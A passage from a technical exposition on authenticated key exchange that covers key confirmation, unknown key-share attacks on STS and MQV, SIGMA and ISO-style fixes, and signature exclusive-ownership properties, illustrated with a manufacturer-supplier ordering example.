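- *Almost-full key confirmation*: when a party accepts, some other session has got far enough that, if it accepts at all, it will have the same key.

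The receiver of the last message can have full key confirmation, while its sender can have only almost-full confirmation. In the STS run, B receives the last message and A sends it.

Fischlin and colleagues applied the definitions to draft 10 of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections. They proved that its full handshake provides key confirmation to both the client and the server. Each side ends the handshake with a message called Finished, which contains a MAC over the messages so far. They found that the full handshake provides key confirmation even without the Finished messages, although the draft described them as its source. The client, for example, gets key confirmation because the server signs a record of the handshake that includes its own fresh key share, and an honest server knows the exponent behind that share, so it can compute the key.

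The result shows that key confirmation doesn't need a dedicated message. But it applies to the draft, and TLS 1.3 has changed since then. The current specification is Rescorla (2026), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*.

### A run that only one side finishes

The usual reference for how far this can go in STS is Lowe (1996), in *Some new attacks upon security protocols*. A completes a run with B that B never finishes with A. Canetti and Krawczyk describe the same sequence for the protocol at the core of IKE. With the numbers used so far:

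1. A sends 8, meant for B. E intercepts it and sends 8 to B from its own address.
2. B replies with 19, its certificate and its encrypted signature. E passes the reply to A unchanged.
3. A's checks all succeed. A accepts the key 2 with peer B and sends message 3, which E throws away.

A has aliveness, because B has just signed the number 8, but A lacks peer awareness. B has a half-finished session with an unknown caller at E's address, and nobody at the supplier has heard of A.

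Whether this is a break depends on the definition. If both sessions carry their peers' names from the start, B's session is with E, so A has accepted without a matching session and the protocol fails. Canetti and Krawczyk confirm that the IKE core is insecure under their 2001 definition for this reason. In the post-specified setting, where a session can learn its peer's name during the handshake, B's unfinished session counts as A's match, and the same protocol is provably secure.

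The second verdict seems closer to the practical harm. E doesn't know the key and can't read or alter the order. B hasn't accepted anything, so its records contain no wrong name and consistency holds. A loses time, though, and may send an order that B cannot read yet and tell the manufacturer that the parts are on their way. Krawczyk classes failures of this kind as denial of service, which an attacker who controls the network can cause anyway.

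### What an acknowledgement adds

A can avoid this by waiting for a fourth message before sending the order. After verifying message 3, B sends a MAC under K_m on the word "accepted" and A's name. When this arrives, A knows that B has finished a session with A.

Including the peer's name in the acknowledgement matters unless the protocol already guarantees consistency, meaning that parties who accept the same key agree on who shares it. Without the name, the acknowledgement shows that B has accepted the key but not whom B believes it shares the key with. If B had accepted the key believing its peer was E, it would send the same tag, and A would find it correct.

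When the handshake ends with the acknowledgement, B is the last sender. If E blocks the acknowledgement, B has finished while A is still waiting. A fifth message from A would make A the uncertain party again, and each further message would shift the uncertainty to whoever sent it. Designers can only choose which party is left uncertain. For a prepaid order it should probably be B, since A is about to commit money, while B loses little by keeping an idle session open for a minute.

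Only two of the protocols Krawczyk discusses give peer awareness to both sides. One is a version of his SIGMA design with an added acknowledgement. The other is an ISO protocol in which each party signs the other's name, so A sees its own name in B's signature before finishing.

### Whether confirmation is worth having

Many widely used protocols and standards list key confirmation as a major design goal, according to Fischlin and colleagues. They also proved that a common method of adding it to a protocol, discussed in the NIST standard SP 800-56A, provides strong key confirmation. Blake-Wilson and Menezes have doubts about explicit key confirmation, but they still recommend usually adding key confirmation and note that MACs take little computation.

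Krawczyk would keep aliveness and peer awareness optional, and he objects to calling a key exchange insecure because it lacks them. Adding them may require extra messages or make it harder to hide the parties' identities. He makes an exception for protocols whose only purpose is to find out whether someone is there.

What key confirmation adds depends on the rest of the protocol. In some key exchanges without signatures, A accepts a key because only someone with B's long-term private key could compute the same one. Suppose E poses as B in such a protocol, using a key share whose exponent it knows. E can't compute the key yet, but if A accepts it and sends the order, E can record the message, steal B's private key a year later, and decrypt it. If A first requires a MAC under the new key, E can't produce one and A stops. Key confirmation therefore gives these protocols forward secrecy against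 active attackers. STS gets the same protection from its signatures, since E can't sign as B.

Gellert, Gjøsteen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Optimal Tightness for Key Exchange with Full Forward Secrecy* that, for many natural protocols, any security proof for the version with added confirmation must become weaker in proportion to the number of parties. With a million agents, the proof would guarantee about 20 bits less security, since 2^20 is roughly a million. An engineer who relies on the proof would have to choose larger keys to make up for this loss, even though the result isn't an attack.

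de Saint Guilhem, Fischlin and Warinschi (2020), in *Authentication in Key-Exchange*, brought most of these notions into one framework. It has separate definitions for authenticating a key and authenticating a party, each in an implicit and an explicit form, along with key confirmation and entity confirmation. It also covers unknown key-share attacks. A designer can use it to state which of these a protocol provides, where "authenticated" would leave the reader guessing.

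### What the tag has to cover

It might seem that key confirmation also prevents the unknown key-share attack. Blake-Wilson and Menezes report that it does for MQV: the basic protocol falls to Kaliski's attack, and the version with key confirmation resists it. But in their version, the tag covers more than an agreed text. B computes

mac(2, B, A, g^y, g^x)

under a key derived from the shared secret, where 2 is the number of the message. In Kaliski's attack, B believes that its peer is E, so it puts E's name where A expects its own. A computes the tag it expects, finds that the two differ, and stops. E can't correct the tag because it doesn't know the key.

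Now suppose B had computed the tag on a fixed word such as "confirmed". A and B hold the same key, so the tag would be correct and A would accept it. B would likewise accept such a tag from A, which shows only that someone who holds the key computed it, not who. If B has recorded the key as shared with E, it will attribute the tag, and the prepayment that follows, to E.

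## How the unknown key-share attack works and what it needs

If the attack on the supplier succeeds, the three agents stand as follows:

| Agent | Has the key | Whom it takes for the other holder | Can read the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | B, correctly | Yes |
| B | Yes | E, wrongly | Yes |
| E | No | Knows that A and B are the holders | No |

E doesn't know the key, and has no influence on it because both key shares arrived unchanged. Unlike a man in the middle, E can't read A's encrypted messages and only passes them on to B.

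Diffie, Van Oorschot and Wiener (1992) first described the attack in *Authentication and authenticated key exchanges*, and it turned out to be common. *Bilateral Unknown Key-Share Attacks in Key Agreement Protocols* (Chen and Tang, 2008) lists six protocols in which researchers had found it, including a repaired version of STS-MAC. For signed Diffie–Hellman, the published attacks differ mainly in what E needs from the certification authority.

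### Signing the key shares again

Take STS without the encryption or the MAC:

1. A → B: 8
2. B → A: 19, cert_B, sig_B(19, 8)
3. A → B: cert_A, sig_A(8, 19)

Krawczyk considers this the most natural way to authenticate a Diffie–Hellman exchange with signatures, and calls it BADH, for "badly authenticated DH". E lets the first two messages through. It holds back the third and instead sends B its own certificate and signature, sig_E(8, 19). E can sign these numbers because both crossed the network unencrypted.

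B verifies E's certificate and signature and stores the key under E's name. A has a genuine signature from B on the right numbers, so it has no reason to suspect an attack. B wrongly takes E's signature as evidence that E picked the secret behind the 8, when it shows only that E has seen the 8 and the 19. B also has no earlier name to compare with E's, because message 1 contains only a number. Adding the sender's name to message 1 wouldn't help, since E could change that too.

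For this attack E needs control of the connection and an ordinary certificate in its own name. The certification authority has done nothing wrong.

Krawczyk showed in 1995 that having each agent sign the Diffie–Hellman key along with the two shares doesn't prevent the attack if the signature scheme allows anyone to recover the signed data, as RSA does. Photuris, an early proposal for securing internet connections, used signatures of this kind. E doesn't know the key, but with RSA it can use A's public key to recover the hash that A signed, and then sign the same hash with its own private key. B then has a valid signature from E on the key.

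### Registering A's public key

In full STS, E can't put its own signature in message 3, because it would have to encrypt the signature under K or compute a MAC on it. So E leaves A's signature alone and replaces the certificate:

1. Some time before the run, E gives A's public key to the certification authority and claims it as its own. The authority issues cert_E, which states that this key belongs to E.
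2. A and B run STS as usual until A sends message 3.
3. E replaces cert_A with cert_E and forwards the rest of the message unchanged.

B checks the signature with the public key in cert_E. The signature is valid because that key is really A's. The encryption or the MAC is also correct because A, who knows K, produced it. The attack therefore works against both STS-ENC and STS-MAC.

B correctly believes that whoever holds K also made the signature, because A holds K and signed. But B also wrongly assumes that the certificate names the signer. Using K in the handshake cannot correct this mistake if K protects only the signature.

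Proof of possession stops this attack. The authority asks E to sign a test message with the private key, which E can't do because only A has that key. But Krawczyk points out that not all authorities require this, and that often there is no authority, for example when people hand out keys themselves or vouch for each other's keys. A supplier that lets customers paste a public key into an account form is also exposed, unless it requires a signature too.

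### Registering a new key during the run

The attack that Blake-Wilson and Menezes published in 1999 gets past proof of possession. It applies to STS-MAC, where message 3 consists of cert_A, sig_A(8, 19) and a MAC on that signature. E can't change the signature without spoiling the MAC. But it may be able to find another public key under which the same signature is also valid:

1. E holds back message 3 and reads A's signature, which STS-MAC sends unencrypted.
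2. E generates a new key pair, chosen so that A's signature on (8, 19) also passes as E's.
3. The certification authority certifies the new public key in E's name.
4. E sends B the new certificate with A's original signature and MAC.

B's checks all succeed, and it stores the key under E's name.

*Method for preventing key share attacks* lists two assumptions behind the attack: the signature scheme allows step 2, and E can get a certificate while the run is still going on. RSA allows step 2, according to Krawczyk, if registrants may choose their own public exponent. The patent application describes getting a certificate in time as plausible where messages are often delayed and the authority is online. An authority that issues certificates automatically would make this easier for E than one where a clerk reviews every application. E can't prepare the new key in advance, because it has to fit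 a signature that A has only just made. Each further run that E attacks needs another new key and certificate.

Proof of possession doesn't help, because E generated this pair itself and has the private key.

STS-ENC resists the version of the attack in which E creates a new key that verifies A's signature, because A encrypts the signature under K and E can't create such a key without seeing it. E can still register A's public key as its own without seeing the signature, since that key verifies everything A signs.

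### What E gains

The bank example retold by Blake-Wilson and Menezes shows what E needs to profit from the attack. A bank's headquarters issues certificates that contain each customer's account information. Customer A runs the handshake with a branch, B, and then sends an encrypted deposit. B has received E's certificate, so it pays the deposit into E's account. The deposit message contains no further authentication, perhaps because the bank wanted to save bandwidth. If the message had named A, B could have noticed that the name didn't match the certificate.

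The supplier is in the same position if B looks up the customer's account from the certificate and A's order contains only a part number, a quantity and the prepayment. B credits the money to E, and E can spend it on parts for itself. The supplier's log contains a correctly completed handshake with E, so the manufacturer may have trouble getting its money back.

*Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes two ways B can use a sender's name. B can hold the sender responsible for a message, as a file server does when it decides whether someone may delete a file. Or B can give the sender credit, as a contest organiser does when it awards a prize for factoring a large number. In this attack, E gets both the credit and the responsibility for A's messages. If A orders on account instead of paying in advance, B sends E the invoice. So E profits only from messages that are worth something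 to their apparent sender.

E also doesn't gain A's privileges. If the manufacturer has negotiated a discount, B won't apply it, because B thinks it is dealing with E. Without the key, E can't insert its own order into the conversation or change A's.

E can't decrypt what A sends over the network, but it may still get to see some of it. Abadi describes a file server that confuses two clients in this way and writes one client's data into the other's files, where the other can read it later. Similarly, B might list A's order in E's account history, where E could log in and see it, including the price that the manufacturer wanted to keep from competitors.

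A could discover the attack from B's replies, which A can decrypt. A person would notice that an order confirmation was addressed to E's company, but a purchasing agent that only looks for an order number might not.

### When the caller is misled

In all of these attacks, the responder B is misled about who it shares the key with. The patent application describes versions that mislead the initiator A instead. Before the run, E registers B's public key as its own. A then contacts E on purpose, perhaps because E also sells parts, and E passes A's key share to B. B replies with its own share and signature. E replaces cert_B with cert_E, which contains the same public key, and forwards the reply to A. A now believes it shares the key with E, while B correctly believes it shares the key with A. If the authority demands proof of possession, E can use the on-line attack instead, creating a key that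 verifies B's signature while A waits for message 2.

In this direction, A credits E with what B sends. In the patent application's version of the bank example, A is the bank branch, B is the account holder, and A pays B's deposit into E's account. Similarly, if A is a purchasing agent buying a market analysis, B might supply the analysis and A might pay E for it.

This direction is harder for E to exploit, because A has to be willing to deal with E. If A wants to reach the supplier and checks the certificate for the supplier's name, it finds E's name instead and stops. B can't make this check, because it takes orders from any customer and doesn't know in advance who will call.

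### When both sides are misled

Chen and Tang call the attacks above unilateral, because only one of the two honest parties has the wrong name. They introduced a bilateral attack, in which both do. It takes two dishonest participants, C and D, each with a valid certificate and signing key. A contacts C, which it takes for a supplier, and D contacts B as a customer:

1. A sends 8 to C. C gives it to D, and D sends it to B as its own key share.
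2. B replies to D with 19 and a signature. D gives the 19 to C, and C sends it to A with a signature of its own.
3. A signs for C, and D signs for B.

A and B now share the key 2, which neither C nor D can compute. A believes it shares the key with C, and B believes it shares the key with D.

The attack works even on a version of STS in which every signature includes the recipient's name. A and C sign messages that name each other, as do B and D, so all four signatures are genuine and name their intended recipients. Another version adds a MAC, but C and D can relay it unchanged because it covers only the key shares.

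In Chen and Tang's example, A is looking for an electronic product. C poses as a seller and colludes with D, who forwards A's request to an honest seller, B, under D's name. A and B then negotiate a price using the key they unknowingly share. A pays in electronic cash encrypted under C's public key, and B delivers the product to D's address.

It is less clear that a handshake should have to prevent this. C and D could instead run two ordinary handshakes, one with A and one with B, and copy every message between the two conversations. They would then hold both keys and could also read the negotiation. The bilateral attack achieves the same fraud but doesn't let them read the negotiation. The difference matters only if some later step relies on the shared key as evidence that there is no intermediary between its two holders.

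Chen and Tang acknowledge that the protocols they examined were not designed to resist the attack, and don't regard them as failures. The usual security proofs don't cover the attack either, because they guarantee nothing about a session whose named peer is corrupt. A names C and B names D, and both C and D are corrupt. The attack therefore doesn't violate consistency, which applies only when one honest party names another.

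### Kaliski's attack on MQV

Protocols without signatures can have the same problem. Blake-Wilson and Menezes give a simple example based on KEA, a protocol that the US National Security Agency declassified in 1998. In KEA, as in MQV, an agent's long-term key is a Diffie–Hellman key. A raises B's public key to A's fresh secret, raises B's key share to A's long-term secret, and adds the two results. B does the same with the roles swapped. KEA requires both agents to check that the public keys and key shares they receive lie between 2 and p − 1.

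Suppose they skip this check. Take p = 23 with base 2, and let B's long-term secret be 3, so that its public key is 2^3 = 8. A picks the fresh secret 4 and sends the key share 2^4 = 16. E has registered the number 1 as its public key. It forwards the 16 to B as its own key share, and sends A the number 1 in place of B's share. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the results are:

- A computes 8^4 + 1 = 3 (mod 23), and believes it shares this with B.
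- B computes 16^3 + 1 = 3 (mod 23), and believes it shares this with E.

The check prevents this attack on KEA. Kaliski's attack on MQV works even if everyone checks everything they are supposed to. Write X for A's key share g^x, and g^a for A's public key. To obtain the session key, B first computes

X · (g^a)^d

where d is a number that both agents derive from X. B then raises the result to a power that only B knows, and hashes it. The key therefore depends on B's peer only through this one product. Kaliski found that E can produce a different key share, Z, and a different public key, g^c, that give the same product:

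Z · (g^c)^h = X · (g^a)^d

B derives h from Z the same way d is derived from X. E registers g^c as its public key, sends Z to B, and passes B's reply to A. A and B compute the same key, but B stores it under E's name. E can't compute the key.

As in the on-line attack on STS-MAC, E has to register its key during the run, because the equation contains A's fresh key share. E knows the private key c, so requiring proof of possession doesn't prevent the attack. Krawczyk (2005) recalls in *HMQV* that people had thought it would. By 2005, several standards bodies had adopted MQV, and the National Security Agency had chosen it for a new generation of cryptography to protect US government information.

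For a long time, the main automated tools for checking protocols couldn't handle this kind of attack because they couldn't represent the multiplication of two key shares or public keys. Giampietro, Sasse and Basin (2026), in *Beyond the Finite Variant Property*, added this ability to one of these tools, Tamarin. The extended tool found known attacks on MQV within minutes.

Key confirmation prevents Kaliski's attack but not the attacks on STS, although STS has key confirmation built in. In MQV with key confirmation, the MAC covers both names, so the MAC check fails if B is mistaken about whom it shares the key with. E can't change the MAC in either protocol, but in STS-MAC it doesn't need to, because the original signature and MAC also verify as E's.

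Krawczyk adds that even MQV with key confirmation fails if E can break into B's unfinished session and read the MAC key before B replies. E can then compute the MAC that A expects, with A's name in it. This requires a much stronger attacker than the others in this section, who never get anything from inside B's machine. But Krawczyk thinks a key exchange should survive this attack, since one exposed session shouldn't endanger another.

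### How serious the attack is

The patent application calls the attack "much more serious" for a protocol with key confirmation than for one without, because of what the software does after the handshake. Software should confirm a key from basic MQV before using it, and some standards require this. If that confirmation covers the parties' names, it exposes the attack before A sends any money. STS has already confirmed the key during the handshake, so a programmer has little reason to add another check. A deposit message without a name, as in the bank example, is then a realistic design.

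As with MQV, the attack doesn't violate implicit key authentication as defined, but the manufacturer has still lost its prepayment.

The attacks also differ in how likely they are to work. To attack the plain signed exchange, E needs only an ordinary certificate. The attack in which E registers A's public key needs only a careless certificate authority. The on-line attack needs a suitable signature scheme, an authority that accepts unusual keys and issues certificates quickly, and for B to wait. Krawczyk calls the full practicality of this last attack "debatable", which seems fair.

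He nevertheless thinks the on-line attack rules out a general proof of security for STS-MAC. Such a proof would assume only that nobody can forge signatures or MACs, and perhaps that the authority checks that applicants hold their private keys. The attack can succeed even when all of these assumptions hold. The security of STS-MAC therefore depends on which signature scheme it uses. An engineer who replaces one unforgeable scheme with another, as many organisations will do when they move to post-quantum algorithms, could make the attack possible without noticing.

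Researchers also disagree about whether the handshake should handle credit at all. Abadi describes two positions, which he attributes roughly to Butler Lampson and Krawczyk. In Lampson's view, a secure channel to a party that takes responsibility for its messages is enough, and a sender that wants credit can include its name in the message. In Krawczyk's view, the handshake should give the stronger guarantee, because people use protocols carelessly and in ways their designers didn't foresee. A year before the on-line attack appeared, Abadi judged STS with key confirmation suitable for giving credit. That judgment now looks too favorable to STS-MAC, and to both versions of STS where authorities don't ask for proof of possession.

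Lampson's approach would have protected the bank's customer. But it works only if every application includes the sender's name in every message that matters, and the receiver compares that name with the one on the channel. If a language model writes A's orders, some may omit the manufacturer's name, and B's software may never look for it. Krawczyk's position seems safer for agents, since the handshake's designers have to get the names right only once.

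## Putting names into the handshake, and what machine-checked analysis found

The handshake itself can keep A's prepayment out of E's account only if it contains the parties' names somewhere E can't change them. Designers have put the names in the data each agent signs, in a MAC under a key derived from the shared secret, or in the derivation of the session key. All three methods can work, but they reveal different information about A and B and place different requirements on the signature scheme. Some published security proofs did not account for those requirements.

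### Signing the recipient's name

The ISO protocol, which comes from a 1993 international standard, adds a name to each signature of the plain signed exchange. Each agent signs the name of the agent it is writing to:

1. A → B: A, 8
2. B → A: B, 19, sig_B(19, 8, A)
3. A → B: sig_A(8, 19, B)

This is Krawczyk's simplified version. The standard also includes the signer's own name in the signed data and adds a MAC, but he considers both redundant.

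To make B store the key under E's name, E has to change the name in message 1 to E, because B otherwise expects A's signature in message 3. B then signs (19, 8, E). A looks for its own name in B's signature, doesn't find it, and stops.

Misleading A doesn't work either. Suppose A contacts E on purpose, and E forwards the opening message to B under A's name. B replies with sig_B(19, 8, A). E can sign the same three items itself, so A accepts E as its peer. But A signs (8, 19, E), and B rejects this because it expects its own name where E's appears. B never accepts the key, so consistency holds.

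Canetti and Krawczyk proved this protocol secure in their 2001 model by showing how to turn any feasible attack on it into an efficient way to break either the Diffie–Hellman assumption or the signature scheme. The protocol doesn't rely on proof of possession. It also requires little computation during the handshake, because neither agent needs to compute g^(xy) until the messages are over. Krawczyk notes that removing any element would make the protocol insecure.

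### Why the sender's own name is not enough

An unknown key-share attack still works if each agent signs its own name. If B signs (19, 8, B) and A signs (8, 19, A), E can replace message 3 with its own name and sig_E(8, 19, E), using an ordinary certificate, and B accepts. A doesn't notice, because B's signature is the same whoever B thinks it is talking to. The signed name adds nothing, because B's certificate already told A whose signature it was.

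Signing one's own name stops E from registering A's public key and passing off A's signature as its own, because the signed data includes A's name. This doesn't protect the plain exchange, which E can attack without A's signature. An attack on STS-MAC does require A's signature, but Krawczyk points out that the on-line registration attack still works there if each agent signs its own name.

These cases answer the puzzle mentioned earlier, in which Krawczyk asks the reader to pick the secure protocols out of four:

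| Each agent signs both key shares and | MAC | Secure? |
|---|---|---|
| the recipient's name | none | Yes (the ISO protocol) |
| its own name | none | No |
| nothing else | on its own name | Yes (SIGMA) |
| its own name | on the signature | No |

### A MAC on the sender's name

Krawczyk proposed SIGMA, short for "SIGn-and-MAc", in 1995 to the working group for IPsec, a set of protocols that encrypt internet traffic. It keeps the signatures of the plain exchange and adds a MAC:

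1. A → B: 8
2. B → A: 19, B, sig_B(19, 8), mac_Km(B)
3. A → B: A, sig_A(8, 19), mac_Km(A)

Here the sender's own name is enough. B will store the key under E's name only if it receives a correct MAC on "E" under K_m. E can't compute that MAC because it doesn't have K_m, and A, which does, only computes a MAC on its own name. E gains nothing by registering A's public key, or by making a new key that verifies A's signature, because the MAC in message 3 is still computed on "A". SIGMA therefore doesn't need proof of possession either.

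STS-MAC uses the same tools but computes the MAC on the signature, which leaves the name unprotected.

The Internet Key Exchange protocol (IKE), which sets up keys for IPsec, uses SIGMA for its signature-based authentication. IKE signs the MAC instead of sending it separately. In version 1, B signs a MAC that covers both key shares and B's name. In version 2, which was still a draft when Krawczyk described it, B signs its own key share, a random number from A, and a MAC on B's name.

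IKE computes this MAC with a function that it also uses to derive keys. According to Krawczyk, this confused analysts, some of whom thought the MAC had something to do with the signature. The MAC's purpose is to tie the name to the key, and an engineer who removed it as unnecessary would turn IKE back into the plain signed exchange.

### Names in the key derivation

The third option leaves the STS-MAC messages alone and changes only what the agents do with the shared secret. Each derives the session key as

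K_s = KDF(g^(xy), A, B)

where KDF is a key derivation function and A and B are the names as that agent understands them. Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, call this design STS-KDF and credit it to Blake-Wilson and Menezes.

If E attacks STS-KDF with a key that fits A's signature, all of B's checks still succeed and B accepts E as its peer. But A derives its key from (2, A, B) and B derives its key from (2, E, B), so their keys are unrelated. B can't decrypt A's order, so it can't credit the prepayment to E. E has only blocked the conversation, which it could have done anyway.

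Neither agent notices this during the handshake, because the MACs use the shared secret directly and the names are added only afterwards. A should therefore wait for a message under K_s before assuming that B has the same key.

*Method for preventing key share attacks* also describes this design, but describes including the names in the signed data as preferable, on the grounds that cryptographers hadn't yet studied key derivation functions well. Nearly two decades later, Jackson and colleagues judged that these functions had "stood the test of time".

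### Whose name an attacker can learn

In the ISO protocol, each agent needs the other's name before it can sign. A sends its name in message 1, before it has checked anything about B, so anyone listening can learn which suppliers the manufacturer deals with.

Encrypting the names protects them only from eavesdroppers. Krawczyk describes a four-message version in which the agents exchange key shares first and then encrypt their names under a key derived from g^(xy). E can still take B's place in the exchange and receive A's name, or start an exchange with B and receive B's name. As a partial remedy, Krawczyk sketches a version in which A first hashes its name together with a random number and sends the hash. B signs the hash, and A reveals the name and the number only after verifying B. This hides A's name from active attackers, but it needs a hash function with stronger properties than usual.

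With SIGMA, an agent can sign without knowing who the other is, so hiding a name is easier. In the variant called SIGMA-I, the agents encrypt their names, signatures and MACs under a third key, K_e:

1. A → B: 8
2. B → A: 19, {B, sig_B(19, 8), mac_Km(B)}_Ke
3. A → B: {A, sig_A(8, 19), mac_Km(A)}_Ke

A sends its name only after verifying B's, so an active attacker can't learn A's name without B's signing key. B's name is safe only from eavesdroppers, because B sends it to anyone who starts a handshake with it. The encryption of message 3 must also detect changes to the message.

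No protocol can hide both names from an active attacker, because one agent has to prove its identity first, before it knows who the other is. SIGMA-I suits the manufacturer, which wants to hide its choice of supplier, and the supplier probably advertises its sales agent's address anyway. An agent that accepts connections but wants to hide its owner from strangers would need the initiator to prove its identity first.

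### SIGMA-R and the reflected messages

SIGMA-R reverses the order by having B wait until it has verified A. Without the encryption, the messages are:

1. A → B: 8
2. B → A: 19
3. A → B: A, sig_A(8, 19), mac_Km(A)
4. B → A: B, sig_B(19, 8), mac_Km(B)

Both agents now follow the same steps, each sending a key share, then its name, a signature and a MAC. This lets E send A's own messages back to it. A sends 8 and receives 8, so it computes the key 8^6 mod 23 = 13. It then sends its name with a signature on (8, 8) and a MAC, and receives the same message back. Everything verifies, so A finishes the run if it is willing to exchange keys with itself.

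E can't do this to SIGMA-I, where A expects B's signature before sending its own. The damage in SIGMA-R seems small. Krawczyk says that A merely ends up with a key of the form g^(x²) instead of g^(xy), and that in some groups an attacker may be able to tell the g^(x²) key from a random one. Still, an agent can't always reject its own name, because a company that runs many copies of an agent under one name may well want them to accept calls from each other.

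Krawczyk gives three remedies, any one of which is enough. The agents can include a different label in each direction, so that A computes a MAC on (0, A) and B on (1, B). They can use a separate MAC key for each direction. Or A can check that the key share it receives isn't its own.

IKE version 1 offers the basic three-message SIGMA in its "aggressive mode". Its "main mode" offers SIGMA-R after two messages of negotiation. Version 2 uses only SIGMA-R when the parties authenticate with public keys. B can decide during a run whether to send its name at once, which is faster, or wait until it receives A's. If both send their names without waiting, the key is still secure, but an active attacker could learn either name.

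### Whether the signature leaves lasting proof

When A runs the ISO protocol, B ends up with A's signature on B's name, which B can show to others. In its standard for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, NIST says that a recipient can use a signature as evidence to a third party that the signer made it. The supplier could therefore prove its contact with the manufacturer to one of the manufacturer's competitors.

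SIGMA largely avoids this. A's signature covers only two key shares, so it doesn't identify whom A was talking to. The MAC covers only A's own name, and it isn't proof to an outsider anyway, because B also holds K_m and could have computed it.

Some people regard such proof as an advantage, but Krawczyk thinks it belongs in the application, where the signer knows what it is committing to. That seems right for a prepaid order. If the companies later disagree about the price, the ISO signature shows that A ran a handshake with B but not what A ordered. A signed order would show the terms A chose to accept.

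### Exclusive ownership and its relatives

The on-line attack on STS-MAC works because unforgeability doesn't stop E from making a second public key that fits A's existing signature.

An RSA example with very small numbers shows how. Let A's public key be the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and suppose that the message hashes to 5. A's signature is 14, because 14^3 mod 33 = 5. E then finds another modulus, 51, and exponent, 13, that also turn 14 into 5, because 14^13 mod 51 = 5. E also has a valid private exponent, 5, since 5^5 mod 51 = 14. So 14 is a valid signature on the same message under both keys, and E can pass a proof-of-possession test for its own key. With keys of realistic size, E chooses a modulus whose prime factors make discrete logarithms easy to compute.

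A scheme has *exclusive ownership* if this is infeasible. Jackson and colleagues distinguish two forms. Under *conservative* exclusive ownership, E can't find a second key that fits the same signature and the same message. Under *destructive* exclusive ownership, E can't find a second key under which the signature fits a different message. In the RSA example, a different message only changes the hash E has to aim for, so the same method works. In practice, a scheme that allows one attack seems to allow the other too.

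Three related properties matter for handshakes:

- *Non-malleability*: nobody can turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message under the same key. ECDSA lacks this.
- *Non-resignability*: given A's signature on a message E doesn't know, E can't produce its own signature on that message. RSA lacks this, as the attack on Photuris showed.
- *Message-bound signatures*: nobody can make a key and a signature that fit more than one message.

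The table combines Jackson and colleagues' results for older schemes with results from *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021). "Yes" means the scheme has the property, and "likely" means Jackson and colleagues conjecture it without proof. A dash marks a property the 2021 comparison doesn't cover.

| Scheme | Exclusive ownership | Non-malleable | Non-resignable | Message-bound |
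|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, PKCS#1 v1.5 | No | No | No | Likely |
| RSA-PSS | No | Likely | No | Likely |
| ECDSA, signer picks base point | No | No | Likely | No |
| ECDSA, fixed base point | Yes | No | Likely | No |
| Ed25519, original | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ed25519, internet standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ed25519, LibSodium library | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Dilithium (now ML-DSA) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
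| SPHINCS+ (now SLH-DSA) | No proof | – | No proof | Yes |
| Falcon (to become FN-DSA) | No | – | No | Yes |

Whether a signature scheme provides exclusive ownership can depend on its parameters and implementation. For ECDSA, it depends on whether the base point, the starting point for its calculations, is fixed in advance. Ed25519 has a few weak public keys under which one signature is valid for almost any message. Jackson and colleagues found that LibSodium rejected these keys while three other libraries accepted them, although all four had the same advertised interface. The maintainers of the other three fixed this or agreed to do so.

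The last three rows describe the schemes as their designers submitted them to the third round of NIST's competition. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) confirms that ML-DSA derives from Dilithium, so the result probably carries over, but the 2021 analysis doesn't cover the final standard. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) reports that SLH-DSA signatures are large, from 7.8 to 49.8 kilobytes, and that NIST hadn't yet published the Falcon standard.

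Moving from RSA to ML-DSA would therefore remove a weakness that the on-line attack needs, while moving from LibSodium's Ed25519 to Falcon as submitted would introduce it. Cremers and colleagues likewise say that, in the protocols Jackson and colleagues attacked, Falcon would allow attacks that LibSodium's Ed25519 prevents.

They also offer a general repair called the BUFF transformation. The signer hashes the message together with its own public key, signs the hash, and appends the hash to the signature. A different public key would change the hash, so the old signature would no longer verify. Falcon's designers have announced that they will adopt the transformation. Samed, Rune and Marc argue in *BUFF properties for FALCON without increasing the signature size* that Falcon can leave out the appended hash and still get these properties. Non-resignability is the least settled of the three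 properties, since later work has produced both positive and negative results about it.

### Testing the variants in Tamarin

Jackson and colleagues used Tamarin to check which versions of STS depend on these extra properties. Tamarin is a program that takes a description of a protocol and a security property, and either finds an attack or proves that none exists in its model.

Tamarin treats a signature as a symbol, sign(m, sk), where m is the message and sk is the private key. One equation describes verification:

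verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true

Here pk(sk) is the matching public key. No other equation makes a verification succeed, so a signature verifies with exactly one public key and one message. The model therefore gives every scheme exclusive ownership, whether or not the real scheme has it. That is why older automated proofs missed the attacks. A Tamarin study in 2012 proved STS-MAC and a repaired version of it secure, although cryptographers had published attacks on them 13 and 12 years earlier, respectively.

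Jackson and colleagues added the missing behaviour. To model a scheme without conservative exclusive ownership, they gave E a function that takes a signature and returns a new private key whose public key also verifies that signature. They modelled the other weaknesses similarly, then used Tamarin to check six versions of STS for three properties: key secrecy, *identity agreement* (another name for consistency) and *strong session agreement* (each party received exactly the messages the other sent).

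| Version | Where the names are | What E can do with signatures | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-MAC | In the certificates | Fit a second key to the same message | Identity and session agreement |
| STS-ID | Both names under each signature | Fit a second key to a different message | Identity and session agreement |
| STS-KSIG | In the certificates, A's sent first | Re-sign an unknown message | Identity and session agreement |
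| STS-SCRYPT | As in STS-KSIG | Make one signature fit many messages | Identity and session agreement |
| STS-ISO | Sender's name under signature and MAC | Alter a signature | Session agreement |
| STS-KDF | Both names in the key derivation | Any of these | Nothing |

Key secrecy held throughout, and with the old signature model all six versions passed every test.

The researchers built the artificial protocols STS-KSIG and STS-SCRYPT to isolate one weakness each. In STS-KSIG, the agents drop the MAC and sign the shared secret along with the key shares. E can't compute the secret, but it can re-sign what B signed to present B's key share to A as its own. STS-SCRYPT prevents this by encrypting each signature for its recipient, but E can still attack it by registering a weak public key and sending a signature that verifies for whatever message the recipient checks.

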